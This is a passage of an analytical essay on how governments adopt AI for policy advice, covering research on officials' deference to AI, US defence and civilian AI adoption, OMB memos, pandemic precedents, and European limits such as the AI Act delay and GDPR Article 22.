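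The original guidance was meant to save energy and money, but it might have made advice worse, since an official who followed it would have put a hard question to a weaker model. The new version places more emphasis on judgment. Under it, officials are responsible for anything they produce or decide with AI, must check it for errors and bias, and should use their department's own systems. But one minister had the guidance rewritten within days, while replacing an old payment system takes years. The speed of the change shows how little protection guidance offers when ministers want more AI.

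### Asking, being influenced and deferring

The surveys and parliamentary answers show that officials ask AI for help. The advice influences an official if she reaches a different conclusion than she would have without it. She defers to it if she follows it without judging for herself whether it is right. Influence is harder to observe than use, and deference is harder to observe than influence. Slow adoption matters to human judgment mainly if it prevents deference.

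Psychologists who study advice often measure influence like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the economist first expects the subsidy cuts to raise consumer prices by 1%. The chatbot predicts 2%, and she settles on 1.6%. She has moved 0.6 of the 1 percentage point between her estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.6, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it in full). Even a weight of 1 wouldn't prove that she deferred, because she may have checked the calculation and found that the chatbot was right.

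Detecting deference requires a test with planted errors, like the one suggested earlier for the ministry's economists. An official who accepts 90% of good recommendations and 85% of bad ones barely distinguishes between them, but a researcher who counted only how often the official accepted good advice would miss this.

The formula also requires a first estimate. An official who consults the chatbot before thinking about the question doesn't have one, so neither she nor her manager can tell how much the answer changed her judgment.

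### What experiments have found

The best-known experiments on officials and algorithmic advice predate the widespread use of chatbots in government. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) describes three that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants. To help them make a decision about teachers' contracts, participants received a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information contradicted the prediction.

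In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud.

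These results count against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They don't show that officials judge advice independently, because people who defer equally to both would produce the same results. The advice was also only a prediction, given without reasons. A chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and rewrite its case for a sceptical minister, which could make people more likely to accept its advice or give them more to check.

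An experiment with management consultants came closer to policy work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4, then a leading model. One task was to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They had the material to find the model's mistake, so at least some of them probably deferred to it.

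Consultants are not officials, and current models would make fewer mistakes on that task, though rarer mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch. The British officials who told the Department for Business and Trade that they often spent less time checking Copilot's work may have been saving time sensibly or deferring to it, and their diaries don't show which. Neither experiment tested officials with a current language model on a decision they would have to defend, so how often they defer to such advice is still unknown.

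### Influence that an official cannot see

*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), a University of Cambridge study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, shows how AI can influence an official who carefully reads everything it gives her. The study compares four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI policy. Officials do similar work when they summarise responses to a public consultation.

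| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including assumptions the texts left unstated |
| Statistical model that groups words | 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations |
| Customised GPT-4 in a chat window, with analysts developing the themes | 713 labelled points, grouped into 12 themes |
| Program that sent each document to a GPT model automatically | 473 labelled points and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into 9 |

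All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in the detail, and the AI models missed important context. The study measured depth against the experts' reading, so it couldn't show whether AI ever read more deeply than the experts did.

The automated method still required judgment, though it seemed to need the least, because somebody had to decide how to merge 57 themes into 9. Turobov and Coyle wrote the merging rules and checked the results against quotations from the documents. They argue that whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist. They want analysts to write down their instructions to the model and a senior official to approve the method.

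The economist using a model on her phone would have no such rules to inspect. If she pasted in four hundred responses about the fuel subsidy and asked for the main concerns, the model would decide which ones to merge. Comments from farmers who said they had no bus to take instead of driving might end up under "cost of living". She could weigh each concern on the list carefully and still never learn about the lack of buses. The model could therefore change the policy as much as if she had deferred to its advice.

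Turobov and Coyle compared methods, so their study can't show how officials react to the results. But it suggests that formal adoption could protect judgment better than a ban would, if it came with written instructions, quotations to check and a named person responsible for the method.

### What slowness still protects

Slow adoption does leave some judgment to people. The economist has to put the argument into words she can defend to her colleagues. Officials who use different chatbots, or none, may also bring different views to a meeting, whereas a single official AI adviser would give everyone the same starting point.

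A minister who receives a recommendation from an official AI system knows where it came from, so she can ask about the system's record and decide how far to trust it. When the same recommendation arrives in a staff memo that doesn't mention the AI, she may give it the trust her staff have earned over many years. The ministry's slow adoption of AI then hides the AI's influence from the minister, who most needs to know about it.

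For policy advice, whether an official forms her own view before consulting AI may matter more than when her ministry buys an AI tool. If the economist writes half a page on what she would do about the subsidy before she opens the chatbot, she can compare its answer with her own, and her head of division can ask why she changed her mind. A ministry could require this immediately, without a contract or a budget, though an official with an hour to write the memo would be tempted to skip it.

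## What happens to slow procedures and legal limits under pressure

A ministry can tell its economists to write down their own view before they consult AI, but an economist can easily skip that step when a minister is waiting for an answer. Agencies are also tempted to skip security tests, impact assessments and appeals, which take weeks or months. Slow procedures protect human judgment in the long run only if agencies follow them even when they are short of time.

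### Defence and civilian agencies in one government

If competition between states overcomes slow technology adoption, the US Defense Department should be far ahead of American civilian agencies in adopting AI. Both answer to the same president and Congress and buy under similar rules, but only the Defense Department has to prepare for war. Its officials do invoke rivalry. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

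The Defense Department also dominates federal spending on AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI, and added up their potential value, the most the government could spend under them. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, a market analysis, covers money that agencies had committed. But the department buys more of almost everything, as the overall contract figures in Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) show.

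| Measure | Defense Department's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | 76% |
| Potential value of those contracts | 98.9% |
| Money committed to AI, fiscal 2022 to 2024 | 72% |
| Money committed to contracts of all kinds, fiscal 2025 | 64.5% |

Vaintrob's range of 70 to 90% therefore fits the number of contracts and the money committed, but not the potential value. On money committed, the department's share of AI spending is only a little larger than its share of all spending. Relative to their total contract spending, it spent about 1.4 times as much on AI as civilian agencies did:

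(72 / 64.5) / (28 / 35.5) ≈ 1.4

This figure is rough because the years don't match exactly. The 98.9% implies a far bigger difference, but it measures potential value, which is a poor guide to what agencies will spend. Across the government, agencies had committed only $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion, or 8%. Deltek also found that civilian agencies' AI spending grew by 20% between fiscal 2022 and 2024, compared with 1% for defence. The department's larger budget explains much of its lead in those years, though its spending may have accelerated since.

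Figures on staff use show a similar pattern. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. The platform had a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk, and 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by late September, and that about 500,000 seemed to use AI almost every day. The 1.7 million total is hard to reconcile with Graham's figure, from the same few days, of more than 2 million users in a single week. Fortune (2026) had reported the 1.7 million total three weeks earlier, so that total may have been out of date.

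Half a million people is about 17% of the Defense Department's workforce. In August, Gallup found daily use of 8 to 17% in the group of American industries that presumably includes government, so the department is near the top of an ordinary range. Its figure is probably lowered by the many soldiers and sailors who have little use for a chatbot. Military competition may not explain the adoption, since the health department gave Claude to all of its staff in the same month that GenAI.mil opened. The Defense Department also promotes GenAI.mil mainly for office work, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether commanders defer to AI.

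### An order to hurry, and a test that still took months

In its official AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told its leaders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". It told them to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. One project develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

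The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board to waive rules that slow AI down. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". But the board may waive only requirements that are not in statute, so rules that Congress has written into law stay in force until Congress changes them.

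Even some of the department's own procedures have survived so far. The strategy calls for new AI models to be available within 30 days of their public release. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, Konkel and Kelley reported a new date of early July (*ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

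That took 203 days from the announcement, nearly seven times the target. The comparison with the target is loose, because adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model already on the platform, and testing may not explain the whole delay. Still, the part of government with the strongest reason to hurry got ChatGPT a year after the civilian agencies, which had been able to order it for a dollar since the previous August.

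Outsiders now find it harder to tell who is responsible for the Defense Department's AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the department renamed its AI office accordingly. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the office's website now lists only two of its leaders. Spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for commanding forces and combining intelligence. Vincent notes that the new name does not change existing rules on AI.

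Rivalry probably explains some of the department's hurry, especially in work close to combat. But the department also has a large budget and a chain of command that can make one tool available to three million people, and it was acting on a presidential directive. Comparing it with civilian agencies can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

### Orders from the White House

Civilian agencies have also been told to adopt AI faster. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed them to remove unnecessary requirements and appoint a chief AI officer to promote the technology, in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Large agencies had 180 days to write a strategy for removing barriers to using AI. In July the administration's AI Action Plan went further and called for every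 federal employee whose work could benefit from a leading language model to have access to one.

Access to chatbots spread quickly, helped by the one-dollar deals that began within weeks of the plan. The effect on other AI projects is less clear. Brookings counted 710 reported uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, and its growth rate implies about 2,130 in 2024. Agencies added about 1,420 uses in the last year of the Biden administration and 1,480 in the first year under Trump. Changes in reporting rules affect both numbers, but the two increases aren't evidence that the new orders sped up adoption much.

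The orders also left more safeguards in place than one might expect. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI soon after returning to office, but M-25-21 still requires agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, train its users, offer appeals, and stop using any system that falls short. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared it with the Biden memo it replaced and found more continuity than change. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and so has some interest in its legacy, but the texts of the two memos support the finding.

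Part of the explanation is that Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring OMB to give agencies guidance on AI. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but OMB still had to have some kind of memo. The laws left much of the content to the White House, so the safeguards remain easier to change than the duty to issue guidance.

### How the American safeguards weakened

The change from the broader 2024 test for high-impact AI to the "principal basis" test was smaller than it looks. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already used "a principal basis" in its core definition of AI that affects rights. The broader wording, "control or significantly influence", appeared in a list of uses that agencies had to presume were covered, including some employment decisions, according to Mondaq's *The Impact of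 New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance*. The 2025 list also uses the narrower wording, and Friedler and Selbst note that the list omits election systems and many uses in education.

For advice, the difference matters most where AI determines what officials look at first. A system that ranks hundreds of tips can determine which ones an investigator never reads, yet her agency can truthfully say that the ranking is not the principal basis for anything she does. The 32 uses that lost their stricter label included AI that sorts threats at FBI field offices. But of the uses that had such a label in 2024 and that Brookings could trace, 85% kept it, and eight other uses gained one.

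Agencies apply the test themselves, sometimes inconsistently. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Officials have used this tool to help decide who is eligible for early release.

The public also lost two protections. The 2024 memo required agencies to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits. Agencies also had to let people choose a human alternative where practicable. The 2025 memo's minimum safeguards include neither requirement. They still include human review and appeals where appropriate, but a claimant who doesn't know that AI was involved has less reason to ask for a review or appeal.

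The deadline for agencies to comply also moved back 16 months, from 1 December 2024 in the 2024 memo to 3 April 2026 in its replacement. In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses still lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. An agency may have tested a system without reporting the test, so missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing.

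FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes two agencies where the rule had some effect when the deadline arrived. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing information for 90 deployed AI uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that failed the standard.

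Other departments avoided the work. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so that the safeguards no longer applied. That may have been correct, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, but the timing also suited the department. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people from photographs. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

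The memo does not "create rights or obligations for the public", so it gives the people affected little recourse. OMB can press an agency to comply, but it is also telling agencies to adopt AI faster.

### What lasted from the pandemic

COVID-19 put public services under more sudden pressure than AI has so far, and enough time has passed to see which changes lasted. In the second half of March 2020, about 950,000 people in Britain successfully applied for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, compared with about 100,000 in a normal two-week period. The Department for Work and Pensions relaxed many of its checks so that it could pay people on time. Partly as a result, overpayments rose from 9.4% of spending on the benefit in 2019–20 to 14.5% the following year. The department later restored checks and reviewed old claims, and by 2024–25 the rate was back below 10%.

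Doctors' appointments changed more permanently than benefits checks, which the benefits department had learned it needed. NHS figures for England show that about 80% of appointments at general practices were face to face before the pandemic, and 47% in April 2020. The share has since recovered to around two thirds, so roughly 40% of the drop has lasted. Patients and doctors had found that a telephone call was often enough.

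Old computer systems were harder to change in the emergency. The crisis made their shortcomings obvious, but nobody could replace them in a month. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's unemployment system could not cope. Congress chose to add a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits partly because many states' systems could not easily calculate a top-up based on each person's wages.

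A legal limit can survive a crisis but be weakened later because keeping it caused delays. Jury trials were slow and hard to hold safely during the Covid-19 pandemic. Courts in England and Wales stopped starting new ones in March 2020 and resumed in May, with jurors spread across larger rooms. The Scottish government proposed holding trials without juries but dropped the plan almost immediately after lawyers objected. The right to a jury survived the emergency, but keeping it lengthened the queue of cases. In December 2025 the British government cited the backlog in England and Wales when it proposed that judges sitting alone should hear many less serious cases.

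None of these services handed its decisions to AI, so the pandemic is only a partial precedent. But it suggests that agencies can suspend a check within days and may take years to restore it. The finance ministry might stop asking for a second opinion on AI advice during an oil shock, intending to start again afterward, but by then it may have moved the people who gave those opinions to other work.

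### A European limit that never took effect

The European Union's AI Act would have imposed duties from 2 August 2026 on many high-risk AI systems, including those that help public bodies decide who gets benefits or asylum. Few laws address deference to AI as directly as the Act, which requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them properly and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

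An amendment that came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies and several governments had complained about costs, and the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so firms did not know exactly what compliance would involve. In this case, slowness delayed a safeguard and allowed the use of AI without it.

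The postponed duties may still apply from the new dates, but officials who start using these systems before then will form their habits without the protection the Act was supposed to provide.

### When a score counts as a decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has held up better. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency might seem able to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends.

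In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. Poor scores led to refusals in almost all cases, but SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Under that reading, the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it under the EU's rule on automated decisions.

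Austria's highest administrative court applied this reasoning to a public body later the same month. The national employment service had built a system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, for advisers to use when deciding what help to offer. The service said that advisers would make the final decision. The court held that the estimate could still count as an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine how much advisers would rely on the estimate.

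In Europe, the disability agency's decisions might also fall under Article 22 if its officials approved almost every AI recommendation, even if they signed each decision. A court would have to consider something close to whether the officials defer to the AI. A high rate of agreement can't settle that alone, so the court would also need evidence such as how long officials spend on each file.

A later ruling made opaque advice harder to use. In February 2025 the EU court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. An agency that can't explain its AI system's recommendations would struggle to meet that standard.

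Governments can still write exceptions for themselves. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. This protects human judgment that slow adoption might otherwise have protected by accident. Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but loosened it in a 2025 act. The act allows most automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can ask for human review, and keeps a stricter rule mainly for sensitive information such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the EU's version.

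### Why some limits held

People under pressure most easily loosened the limits they could change themselves. The Department of Energy could relabel its own software, and OMB didn't need Congress's approval to drop the duty to tell people about AI. Changing a statute requires many more people to agree, usually in public, which is why the Barrier Removal Board's powers don't extend to statutes.

Who can complain also matters. M-25-21 and the SCHUFA ruling set much the same test, based on how much weight an AI system's output carries in a decision. In the United States, the agency applies the test to its own system, while in Europe a person who has lost a loan or a benefit can go to a court that has no AI project of its own to protect. The woman with a bad credit score in the SCHUFA case therefore got a stricter reading of the European rule than many American agencies gave their own.

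Timing may help explain why the AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed while Article 22 survived. Nobody had yet won a case or built a procedure under those duties, so postponing them removed a protection that people had never used. Article 22, by contrast, had applied for more than five years by the time of the SCHUFA ruling.

A legal limit may not last, even if it is set by statute or upheld by the courts. Caputo describes how, in June 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress stop the president from firing the heads of expert agencies at will. The administration has also reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. An official in one of those posts will find it harder to insist on an impact assessment that her superiors want to skip, even if the rule requiring it hasn't changed.

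Nearly all of these protections concern decisions about individuals. Article 22 would cover an automated decision to stop a pensioner's fuel payment, but not the minister's decision to cut the subsidy for everyone. The main limits on the minister's decision are the finance ministry's internal rules, which the ministry can relax in an afternoon.
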